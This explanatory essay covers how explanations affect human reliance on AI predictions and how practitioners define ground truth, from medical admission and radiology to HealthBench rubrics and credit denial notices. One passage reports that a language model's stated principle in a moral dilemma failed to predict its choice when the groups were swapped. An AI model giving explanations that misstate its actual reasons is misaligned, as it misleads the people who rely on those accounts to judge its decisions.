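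### Removing or contradicting people's intuitions

According to Chen and colleagues' theorem, an explanation can improve a person's decisions only through that person's intuitions about the task. They also ran an experiment to see how people respond when they have no such intuitions or when an explanation contradicts the intuitions they have.

Researchers asked 242 American adults to judge whether each of eight people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave only an age and a level of education. Half described people aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree, and half people aged 46 to 49 with a middle school education. An invented model made a prediction and marked one of the two features as more important. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B", so that participants could make little use of their ideas about age and education.

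These participants agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the 136 who saw the real names. Chen and colleagues call this over-reliance, but that term seems too strong. The profiles were invented, so nobody could be right or wrong about them, and their own theorem implies that someone with no intuitions can do no better than follow the prediction.

The researchers had assumed that people would think education matters more than age and that income rises with both. Only 70 of the 136 held these views. The table shows how often those 70 agreed with the model:

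| Prediction | Feature named | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fits their views | Education | 91% |
| Fits their views | Age | 84% |
| Contradicts their views | Age | 25% |
| Contradicts their views | Education | 22% |

In the top two rows, the predictions are the same and only the explanation changes. Naming age contradicted both views, because it presented youth as the reason for a high income or middle age as the reason for a low one. This lowered agreement by a statistically significant 7 percentage points. When the prediction itself contradicted people's views, agreement was 59 points lower if the explanation named age and 69 points lower if it named education. So people noticed the named feature, but they seem to have judged the prediction mostly by whether it matched the answer they would have given.

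The experiment also shows that people can disagree widely about which features are relevant, even when the question is familiar and has a definite answer. Nearly half of those asked did not share the researchers' views about how age and education affect a person's income. Two doctors who define need differently have a further reason to disagree about which features matter.

### People thinking aloud

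In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), a different team, Chen, Liao and colleagues, asked 26 people to think aloud as they used explanations. Half judged incomes from census profiles, and half guessed which of five professions matched an online biography. Each person judged 16 cases alone, then again with a model's predictions. For eight of the cases, the explanation was a score for each feature, and for the other eight it was the two most similar past cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer.

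Participants voiced three kinds of intuition. The first was about the answer itself. For example, one participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver because he believed that hauling private goods paid well. The second was about features, and participants often went beyond the ones listed. They combined age, education and occupation into a "career stage", or wondered what kind of engineer somebody was. The third was about the limits of AI systems, such as a suspicion that the model was biased about gender.

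Feature scores could disturb a judgment that had been right. Someone reading a biography described scanning the colored words instead of reading the text. In a few cases, people abandoned a correct answer that the model shared because they disagreed with a detail of the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature. The counts that Chen, Liao and colleagues report give the following rates of correct answers:

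| Help given | Income, model right | Income, model wrong | Profession, model right | Profession, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 41% | 68% | 47% |
| Prediction and feature scores | 86% | 18% | 89% | 23% |
| Prediction and similar cases | 91% | 38% | 85% | 49% |

With feature scores, people did better when the model was right but much worse when it was wrong. Similar cases also helped when the model was right, and people did about as well as before when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy with similar cases was 71% on both tasks, compared with about 60% alone and 62.5% for the model.

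That last comparison makes the combination of person and model look too good, because the researchers chose 10 cases that the model got right and 6 that it got wrong. On other test data, the model was right 80.8% of the time about incomes and 75.4% about professions. If people had behaved the same way with the model's usual share of errors, they would have been right about 81% and 76% of the time, about as often as the model alone, though they might behave differently with a more accurate model.

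No group saw predictions without explanations, so the fall in accuracy when the model was wrong may have come from the prediction rather than the feature scores. The comparison between feature scores and similar cases is more informative. But the sample was small, most participants had experience with machine learning, and Chen, Liao and colleagues call the numbers exploratory.

The similar cases also had the advantage of coming with true answers, which is especially relevant when the target is underspecified. When the model had been wrong about both cases, people took this as a warning and often overrode the model. A hospital could show its doctors two similar patients, but it would first have to decide which true answer to print for them. If it printed "did not need admission" because neither patient entered intensive care or died, a doctor who cares whether patients can manage at home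 might distrust a correct warning, or trust a label that her own definition would reverse.

### Predicting what a model will do

The human data in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and the models were narrow classifiers that sorted reviews, biographies or records. Current language models can explain their answers in sentences. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February 2026, tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. The ground truth in this test is well defined because it is what the model actually does.

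*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covers 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. The researchers then changed one or two features of the case, using a real case from the same dataset wherever possible. Five other language models predicted the model's answer to the changed case, first without the explanation and then with it. No people made predictions, so the results do not show how much a doctor or a loan officer would learn from the same explanations.

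Explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model being explained. The researchers also divided each gain by the largest gain possible. If predictions are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. By this measure, the models' explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible gain.

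Much of this benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers replaced some explanations with ones from a different model that had given the same answer, the replacements achieved about nine tenths as much of the possible improvement as the originals. As with the random heatmaps, an explanation from the wrong source still helped. But another model's explanation is much more informative than random words, because it may describe reasons that both models use. The difference between the originals and the replacements was small but consistent across all five families of models, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

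The gain was smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6% of the possible improvement, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers at stake, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle failed to predict this choice, and people can see that even if they disagree about what the car should do.

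Even this truth is somewhat uncertain, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve 78% of the possible improvement. Its explanations yielded 36%, so inconsistency accounted for only part of the shortfall.

### Decisions without an agreed answer

An experiment on "needs admission" could not simply copy these designs. If the experimenter gave doctors a definition of need, she would learn how well they applied it, but not whether explanations help doctors who use their own. If she gave no definition, she would mark some doctors wrong for disagreeing with hers. Hullman and colleagues similarly point out that experiments that leave participants to rely on background knowledge also grade them on how closely their beliefs match the researchers' data.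 A participant whose beliefs about flight delays differ from the data may be mistaken, but a doctor who defines need differently from the experimenter may not be.

Hullman and colleagues suggest that researchers could first study what people in a given setting value, then include those values in the instructions for new participants. A hospital could ask its doctors how much intensive care or death should count compared with a later return to the hospital, and run the experiment with the weight most of them chose. The result would apply to that weight. Doctors who preferred a different weight could ask for the decisions to be rescored, but they might have made different decisions if given their own weight from the start.

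Researchers could also score the same decisions by several definitions of a correct decision. If an explanation improved decisions by all of them, doctors would not need to agree on one before using it. If it helped by one definition and did harm by another, adding participants would make both estimates more precise but would not settle which definition to use.

Without choosing a definition of need, researchers can measure whether doctors change their decisions when the software names different features, as Chen and colleagues did with age and education, and whether explanations make doctors agree more often. But doctors may agree more because the explanations helped them notice something they had overlooked, or because the explanations led them to adopt the definition on which the software was trained. Suppose the hospital trained its software to predict returns and the software keeps printing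 "lives alone". A doctor who used to admit patients only for serious illness might start to give that reason more weight. If an experiment scored her against recorded returns, this would count as an improvement, even if she had only changed her mind about what need means.

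## How practitioners settle on a working ground truth

A hospital deciding whether to buy software cannot wait for its doctors to agree about need. To judge the software, it picks a reference standard, which is the test, panel or rule that a field accepts as its working ground truth. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes a hospital whose managers trusted other people's reference standards until they had to choose their own.

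### Five tools in one hospital

The researchers spent 11 months of 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital. They sat in on 31 meetings and interviewed the managers, most of whom also practiced as radiologists, while the department considered five AI tools. One tool outlined brain tumors on scans, and another estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. Two looked for breast cancer, one on mammograms and one on ultrasound images. The fifth picked out urgent chest X-rays.

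The developers reported high accuracy, usually as an AUC, which is the probability that a tool scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one. The AUC was 0.99 for the bone-age tool and 0.93 for the mammogram tool, 0.11 higher than the radiologists' score. The managers then tested the tools on the hospital's cases, using its specialists' answers as the correct ones, and none of the five tools met expectations. One manager complained that the brain-tumor tool's outline included half the scalp and missed the important parts of the tumor.

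To find an explanation, the managers examined how the developers had obtained their labels. The radiologists who read mammograms for one developer had seen only the current images, so that people and software would work from the same information. In ordinary practice, a radiologist who ignored a patient's earlier images would be committing malpractice. Lebovitz and colleagues call the recorded answer the experts' "know-what" and the practice of reaching it their "know-how", which includes comparing images over time, ordering another test and asking a colleague. A label records only the know-what, and experts working without their usual methods may give worse answers than they would on the job.

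The managers also began to doubt their own labels. Radiologists estimate bone age with different atlases, and draw a tumor's border in several accepted ways. For the chest tool, the managers had changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" to suit their purposes.

These doubts make the pilots harder to interpret. If a bone-age tool learned from one atlas, it will seem to make mistakes in a hospital that uses another, and the study does not separate such differences from real errors. It also reports the pilot results mainly through the managers' remarks. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), a shorter account for business readers, says only that "several" tools did extremely poorly. For the mammogram tool, the 2021 study lists biopsy results as the ground truth, while the 2023 article says that the developers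 used a panel's readings of single mammograms. If they used biopsies, the tool's score had a firm basis, and only the comparison with radiologists was unfair.

The managers took three of the tools further without establishing how accurate any of them was. They were so unhappy with existing ways of measuring tumors that they thought even a flawed tool might be an improvement, and they reasoned similarly about bone age. The chest tool would only reorder the queue, and a radiologist would still read every X-ray, so a false alarm would do little harm. They left the future of the two breast tools undecided. According to the 2023 article, they decided to design a new breast cancer tool with better labels.

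Lebovitz and colleagues think that explanations of a tool's output could reveal where the tool leaves out part of the experts' know-how. They add that explanations cannot make up for poor labels or a field's lack of a uniform standard.

### Majority votes

A hospital that has no decisive test can ask several experts and take a vote. Suppose that three radiologists read each scan, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

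$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.512+0.384=0.896$$

If a hospital pays for three readings of every scan and takes the majority vote, its labels improve from 80% to 89.6% correct, provided the readers make errors independently. The vote cannot correct errors that the readers share, so if they always made the same mistakes, the labels would still be only 80% correct.

The calculation also assumes that each case has one right answer. Suppose that three doctors vote on whether the frail man with a mild infection and nobody at home needs admission. Two of them define need by illness, so the correct answer for them is no. The third asks whether he can manage at home, so for her it is yes. Each applies her own definition correctly 80% of the time. The majority says no if the first two both do, or if one of them does and the third doctor slips:

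$$0.8^2+2\times0.8\times0.2\times0.2=0.64+0.064=0.704$$

The vote is therefore right 70.4% of the time by one definition and 29.6% by the other. If the hospital replaced one of the first two doctors with someone who shares the third doctor's definition, these figures would swap. The 89.6% figure still holds for patients on whom the definitions agree, but not for the frail man. On average, only 40% of a much larger panel with the same mix of definitions would vote yes, so the panel would decide no almost every time, and its label would look more reliable but be no better founded.

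Someone who sees only the winning label cannot detect this. The individual votes would give a clue, because three doctors who share a definition split 48% of the time, while the mixed panel splits 84% of the time on patients like the frail man.

### Panels that discuss each case

Experts can also discuss a case before they settle on an answer. One may point out something another missed, and they can weigh the patient's history and later progress along with the test results. A panel can therefore use more of its members' knowledge than a vote on a single image can.

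*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that used expert panels. More than a third were about psychiatric disorders, and half of those were about dementia. Of the studies that reported panel size, 46% used panels of only two people. Nearly all the panels worked from written summaries, and panels in only nine studies also saw original material such as scans. Even a panel may therefore lack much of the information its members would use at work.

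Only 29 of the 81 published studies reported how their panels handled disagreements. Some brought in another expert, others took the majority view, and one study of heart disease counted the disease as absent whenever the panel disagreed. Treating doubtful cases as healthy involves a judgment about whether a missed case is worse than a false diagnosis, but a reader who sees only the final labels would not know that this judgment had been made.

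*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that strong personalities can dominate a panel's discussion. It also describes incorporation bias, which can occur when panel members know the result of the test they are helping to evaluate. If doctors read the software's printed reasons before deciding who had needed admission, those reasons could influence the standard the hospital then uses to judge the software. Withholding the reasons prevents this, but every case still takes several experts' time.

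### Composite standards and latent class models

A composite reference standard replaces discussion with a fixed rule for combining several imperfect tests. For example, researchers may count a patient as infected if either a laboratory culture or a genetic test finds the bacterium. Anyone who applies the rule to the same test results gets the same answer, and the rule costs little to use if the hospital already does both tests. But a rule requiring both tests to be positive would be just as reproducible and would label some patients differently.

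The choice of rule can also determine which feature ranks first. A hospital might compromise between the two doctors by counting a patient as a true case if he has either of the outcomes they proposed to record. If no patient has both outcomes, the probabilities add up to

$$p_1+p_2=0.15+0.35L+0.25A$$

For the patient with high lactate who lives alone, the Shapley values are 0.175 for lactate and 0.125 for living alone, so lactate comes first. The rule affects the ranking in the same way as setting the weight w to 0.5. By using it, the doctors would have decided that a death counts no more than a return, though they might think they had avoided choosing between their definitions.

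Latent class models avoid a fixed rule by treating the truth as an unobserved variable and estimating it from how the tests agree. Suppose that three tests each give a result y, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Let π be the share of patients with the disease, s the probability that a test is positive in someone who has it, and c the probability that it is negative in someone who does not. If the tests err independently, the probability of any pattern of results is

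$$P(y_1,y_2,y_3)=\pi\prod_{k=1}^{3}s_k^{y_k}(1-s_k)^{1-y_k}+(1-\pi)\prod_{k=1}^{3}(1-c_k)^{y_k}c_k^{1-y_k}$$

The first term covers patients with the disease and the second covers those without. The seven unknowns are π, three values of s and three of c. Three tests can produce eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. That is just enough to estimate the accuracy of all three tests without knowing who is ill.

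When tests tend to make the same mistakes, there are more unknowns to estimate, so the analyst needs more tests or more assumptions. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of methods for evaluating tests without a perfect standard, cites studies in which models with different assumptions all fitted the data well but gave different estimates of accuracy. This is model multiplicity again, here affecting the standard that would be used to judge other models.

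The analyst also decides what to call the two groups that the model finds. If three doctors replace the tests and two of them share a definition of need, the model will tend to treat that definition as the truth and the third doctor's disagreement as error. The model needs no new tests or readings, but it can make one definition of need look like a finding from the data.

### How a lender's data team chose its target

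Many teams have neither a panel nor spare tests and must build a target from the records they have. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe one such team, drawing on six months that one of them spent as a data scientist at an American company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the leads' quality so that dealers would keep buying them.

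The staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it was the person's salary, and others thought it was whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and decided to count a lead as good for a dealer if that dealer would finance the purchase. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved for financing, so the data scientists had too few examples to learn from.

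The team turned to credit scores, which influence dealers' decisions. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. The business analysts then pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. The team now defined a good lead as someone with a score above 500, and tried to predict which of the leads without scores met that threshold.

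Many people scored between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cutoff. The models did little better than chance at separating those above it from those below. A commercial dataset might have helped, but the team could not find out without buying it, and decided not to. Two months later the company halted the project.

Each new definition avoided a shortage of data at little expense, but it also changed which features could be relevant. Whether a dealer had the right car in stock might be a good reason to send him a lead, but it gives no information about the applicant's credit score. The new definition affected applicants too. Someone with a score of 480 might have been matched with a dealer willing to lend, but with the cutoff in place, perhaps no dealer would have seen the application.

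Passi and Barocas do not conclude that the earlier definition was better. Matching people with dealers who had approved similar applicants could have preserved those dealers' biases, while the cutoff might have led dealers to consider people they had previously overlooked. The team did not explicitly debate these consequences. Afterwards, a business analyst said the failure occurred because it was difficult to tell one kind of bad credit from another. By then, he was describing the problem in terms of the latest definition rather than the quality of leads.

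Passi and Barocas saw similar negotiations in other projects at the company. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), based on interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, likewise found that they put targets together from data they already had. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) recommends checking whether the chosen target predicts related outcomes, the same easy check that a child-protection agency could use. CarCorp could have compared its cutoff with the few approvals that dealers had reported, but even if the two matched closely, the staff would have had to decide whether approval was what they meant by quality.

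### Keeping the disagreement

All these methods produce a single answer for each case. Högberg and colleagues, drawing on work by the computer scientist Barbara Plank, regard label variation as information that a majority vote discards. A label distribution keeps this information by recording the share of people who chose each label. If three of five doctors would admit the frail man and all five would admit a man in septic shock, a majority vote gives both men the same label, while a label distribution shows 60% support for admitting the frail man and 100% for admitting the man in septic shock.

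Developers can train and test a model on these shares. Suppose that the model gives the frail man a probability q of needing admission, and the developers average its squared error over the five doctors' answers:

$$0.6(1-q)^2+0.4q^2$$

The error is lowest, at 0.24, when q is 0.6. A model that is certain he needs admission has an error of 0.40. Developers who score models this way therefore favor one whose output reflects how divided the doctors are.

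Estimating a distribution well requires many labels. If 60% of all doctors would admit the man, a random panel of five will split three to two in favor only 35% of the time. The distribution also doesn't show why people disagreed. A share of 60% could come from two groups with different definitions, or from doctors who share a definition but find the case hard to judge. To tell these apart, the hospital would have to record who gave each label and ask for their reasons, which takes still more work.

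Högberg and colleagues also propose building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing a model's results on each. They cite a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, who collected new test images for ImageNet, a well-known set of labeled photographs. Changing how they sampled the images could greatly alter the accuracy of existing models, even when the images came from the same source.

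In the admission example, suppose that the software recommends admission for everyone with high lactate, which is half of the patients. The hospital could check how many true cases it catches under each doctor's definition:

| Ground truth | Share of true cases that the software catches |
|---|---|
| Intensive care or death within 48 hours | 87.5% |
| Return within 7 days | 55% |

Choosing half the patients at random would catch 50%. A hospital would make the software look excellent by publishing only the first figure, and nearly useless by publishing only the second.

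Unlike a single score, the comparison shows how much the choice of definition matters. Practitioners still have to choose a definition, and the comparison omits any for which the hospital has no records. Högberg and colleagues accept that additional datasets and tests cost money, but think the expense should be weighed against the harm from software that works less well than its users believe.

### Rubrics for open-ended answers

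A language model can answer a medical question well in many different ways, so no single label can serve as the ground truth. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to score such answers. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes a rubric as a set of criteria, each worth a positive or negative number of points, that a grader marks as met or not met. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the physicians' work took 11 months.

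Under a rubric, two answers that share only their good advice can both earn full marks. A rubric also shows which features of an answer count and how much, whereas a majority vote doesn't record the voters' reasons. But someone has to choose how many points each feature is worth. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, and 2 points each for five smaller pieces of advice. An answer that mentions only the ambulance gets 10 out of 20, and so does one that gives all the other advice but leaves out the ambulance. *ClinConsensus* uses a fixed 30 criteria per case and requires an answer to cover a minimum number of them, partly so that strengths in one area can't simply make up for gaps in another.

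Physicians can still disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians. Each case paired one answer with one criterion and usually had two graders. The graders disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two graders choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time. HealthBench reports 55% to 75% agreement among physicians, apparently by a different measure, and similar agreement between physicians and the language model that OpenAI used as a grader.

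Only 2.4% of the variation in the physicians' marks came from some grading more strictly than others, while 15.8% came from differences between criteria. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of this remainder came from physicians being inconsistent.

They did find a pattern in some conversations that physicians had separately classified by type of uncertainty:

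| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Fuller descriptions of the patients might therefore reduce disagreement, although these categories explained only about 3% of the variation. An underspecified target could still be harmful even though the figure for medical ambiguity is low. Physicians who are unsure which treatment works best may still agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty, whereas the two doctors disagree about the target.

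Newer benchmarks try to make rubrics easier to write or better founded. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a language model drafts the criteria for each case, and physicians request changes until they are satisfied. This saves them from writing criteria from scratch, but they may accept a draft that differs from what they would have written themselves. *WHBench* (2026), a test of answers about women's health, collected answers to each question from four to six clinicians, who could not see one another's. It scores models on 23 criteria weighted by the severity of the possible harm.

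*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, objects that the physicians behind HealthBench gave no transparent rationale for how they weighted the criteria and did not formally link them to medical evidence. Its own rubrics are generated automatically from clinical guidelines. This makes the source of each criterion easier to check and suits questions that the guidelines answer, but guidelines also reflect somebody's judgment about which outcomes matter. If the two doctors wrote a rubric for "needs admission", they would have to decide how many points to give for high lactate and for living alone. They would still disagree about the numbers, but anyone who used the rubric could see what they had decided.

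## How practitioners choose which features to show

A hospital that has chosen a reference standard still has to decide which features its software will show. The software may compute a score for every feature in a patient's record, but a doctor has time to read only a few. Someone has to choose an attribution method, a comparison group and how many features to show.

### What data scientists do when methods disagree

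Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used attribution methods in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The data scientists minded when two methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature had raised or lowered the score. They did not mind if the methods gave a feature different numbers, since 24 of them thought the numbers were not comparable. One described two explanations of the same loan refusal. A bankruptcy counted toward the refusal in the first and against it in the second, and this person would have trusted the prediction only with the first.

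Krishna and colleagues then measured how often methods disagree. One measure is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share three features score 0.6. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. They applied six methods to a model that sorts news articles by topic and compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1.

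An online survey of 25 participants (24 according to the paper's introduction) examined how people choose between conflicting explanations. About half the participants came from universities and half from industry. Each saw five pairs of explanations for a model that rated criminal defendants as high or low risk. In 68% of their answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Whenever they saw any disagreement, they could choose one explanation or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, 66.7% of the time and the Gradient × Input method 7% of the time.

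Participants' most common reason for a choice was that one method had a better theory or was more recent (33%). The next was that one explanation better matched their intuition (32%), followed by the suitability of LIME and SHAP for tabular data (23%). Relying on intuition is risky when checking a model, because a faithful explanation of a faulty model should look strange.

The paper also reports that, of the 14 participants who said they met such disagreements in their own work, 86% had either an arbitrary rule for resolving them or no rule. Seven had personal rules of thumb, such as choosing the method that was easiest to implement, and five had no answer. The other two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The percentage is very uncertain because the group was so small.

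No direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest later evidence is the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which 70.6% of participants used feature attribution. Together they named 16 attribution techniques, and 38.2% of participants had no way to fit explanations into their work. The survey covered different questions, but its results do not suggest that practitioners have settled on a standard method.

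### Features that clinicians cannot check

Unlike data scientists, who know which methods they are comparing, doctors usually see only the result. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany about a tool being developed to look for early signs of cachexia in patients with lung cancer. Cachexia is a potentially fatal wasting of muscle and sometimes fat, which doctors can currently recognize only after symptoms appear. The tool uses PET/CT scans, which show the body's structure and chemical activity.

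The researchers showed each clinician a mock-up for an imaginary patient. It listed measurements of muscles, organs and fat in order of their Shapley values, with the top five set apart. Seven clinicians considered an explanation essential and four thought it would be nice to have. Seven said they were familiar with the listed features and five said they were partly familiar, but some of them knew little more than the names.

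Ten of the 13 said they could not use the explanation to judge whether the tool was right. The two who said they could were nuclear medicine specialists, who work with such scans. One of the others said he could check the result only in retrospect. So the doctors who treat these patients, and would have to tell them why they needed treatment, could not use the explanation. This problem would remain even if the Shapley values described the model perfectly.

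The study was small and recorded what clinicians thought they could do, not how they decided about real patients. But it suggests that developers should find out who will read an explanation before they choose a model's features. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) proposes choosing features partly for how well people understand them. This might not suit the cachexia tool, which may need unfamiliar measurements to detect the disease early.

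### Two surveys at a car manufacturer

Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, asked BMW staff what they wanted to see in explanations of a model's recommendations. The model recommends how much the company should contribute to parts and labor when it helps pay for repairs as a gesture of goodwill. Staff who use, build or review the model answered two surveys, the first about types of explanation and the second about ways of presenting them.

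In the first survey, people found all the types of explanation useful and showed little preference. Haas and colleagues suspect that many did not understand the differences, because the survey described the explanations only in words. The team had expected staff, who already worked with a rule-based system, to want rules. Feature importance seemed to suit them better, perhaps because the old system had grown so complicated that its rules no longer explained much.

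The second survey showed 23 people concrete examples of four designs. They preferred a text that ranked the features and included some of the decision logic. The estimated share who preferred it was between 31% and 69%, compared with 25% if people had chosen at random. The text did not show how much each feature contributed, so a reader could not tell whether the top feature mattered much more than the next one or only slightly more.

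The typical participant agreed that the explanation had increased their trust, that they would follow the model's suggestion because of it, and that it would help them work faster. But the survey did not test whether their decisions improved. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, summarized in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answers even when the answers were wrong. Haas and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest monitoring decisions for signs of it. BMW funded their study and employed two of its authors.

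The team also noticed that explanations led staff to discuss whether the model was fair and whether human assessors had been biased. These discussions may be more valuable than the reported trust, because they can reveal disagreements about what a good decision would be.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have less freedom to choose which features to show. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must disclose its "principal reasons". According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation (*Comment for 1002.9*, as of August 2026), these reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.

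This standard requires the notice to be faithful to the lender's actual reasons, even if those reasons reflect poor judgment. If a scoring system counted the age of an applicant's car against her, and this was a principal reason for the decision, the lender must say so even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The notice does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. It may say "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly.

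The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes four as the maximum, which is stricter than the commentary's wording. The paper also notes that neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defines a principal reason.

The commentary gives lenders two example methods for finding the principal reasons in a scoring system. They can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. They can also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either.

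Suppose that a lender adds up points for income and credit history:

| | Income | History |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 20 | 30 |
| Average of barely approved applicants | 35 | 40 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 45 |
| Shortfall against barely approved applicants | 15 | 10 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 10 | 15 |

The applicant falls furthest short on income when compared with barely approved applicants, but on credit history when compared with all applicants. Her total shortfall is 25 points either way, and the lender may use either comparison. When a score just adds up points for each feature, the shortfalls on each feature are also Shapley values, with the comparison group's average as the baseline.

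With only two factors, the lender could name both, and the choice of comparison group would affect only their order. If it scored a dozen factors and named four, that choice could determine which ones the applicant heard about. An applicant who wants to qualify next time might prefer to be compared with people who were barely approved. But even if she raised her income score by the full 15 points, she would have only 65, while that group averaged 75.

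Many modern credit models do more than add points. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes comparing a rejected applicant with a reference point among applications the model would accept, then dividing the difference in predicted default risk among the features. Someone still has to pick the reference point. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) tries two ways of choosing comparison applicants from a passing band and notes that the Shapley rule requires neither.

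That paper also sorts an applicant's data into six groups and computes one Shapley value for each. This requires only 64 runs of the model per comparison, one for each combination of groups. But a bad result for the revolving credit group, which includes credit cards, could mean that the applicant owes too much, that her limit is low, or that she uses too much of it. The lender still has to decide which of these to name in the notice.

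The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, and the changes took effect on July 21. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that they removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because it affected groups unequally. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* also lists changes to the rules on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programs. Neither summary mentions a change to denial notices. In May 2025, the CFPB had withdrawn a 2022 circular on denial notices and complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the commentary on Regulation B makes no exception for such algorithms.

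The law limits which explanations lenders may give, but it doesn't single out one as correct. It also doesn't define what lenders should count as a bad loan. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes why a system refused someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. A denial notice explains only why the system refused credit.

### Stating the target and the comparison

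A simple way to deal with the ambiguity is to print the target and the comparison next to the reasons. In the admission example, the software could print, "Compared with all patients, this man is more likely to return within 7 days, mainly because he lives alone." A doctor who defines need by illness would then know that the main reason concerns the patient's chance of returning rather than how ill he is.

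Researchers have begun to ask for similar details in published studies. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for papers that use attributions. Their survey is organized around five choices, though not every method involves all of them:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- what the case is compared with
- which path a method follows from the comparison to the case, if it adds up the model's sensitivity along the way
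- which altered inputs count as close to the case
- what total a method preserves when it passes importance backward through a neural network

The five choices cover how the method analyzes a model's output but not what that output is supposed to predict, so a hospital would itself have to add the target.

A longer explanation also takes more work to read. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a 2018 study by Narayanan and colleagues in which larger explanations slowed down the 100 participants and made them less satisfied. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes studies in which many participants spent very little time on the explanations. A hospital should therefore probably give the target, comparison and reason in one sentence and leave the technical choices to a separate document.

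Someone who states the comparison can still choose a convenient one. A lender could compute reasons against both permitted groups, keep whichever list looked better, and report the comparison honestly. This would be harder if the lender had to choose one group in advance and use it for every applicant.

### Features that stay important across models

A hospital can also check whether its reasons depend on which of several good models it trained. In 2019 Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed reporting each feature's lowest and highest importance among all models of a given type whose error is close to the best. A hospital could apply the same idea to a single patient. If every good model of returns gave living alone a Shapley value between 0.10 and 0.14 for him, and gave lactate a value between 0.01 and 0.05, the software could safely name living alone as the main reason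 for his predicted risk of returning.

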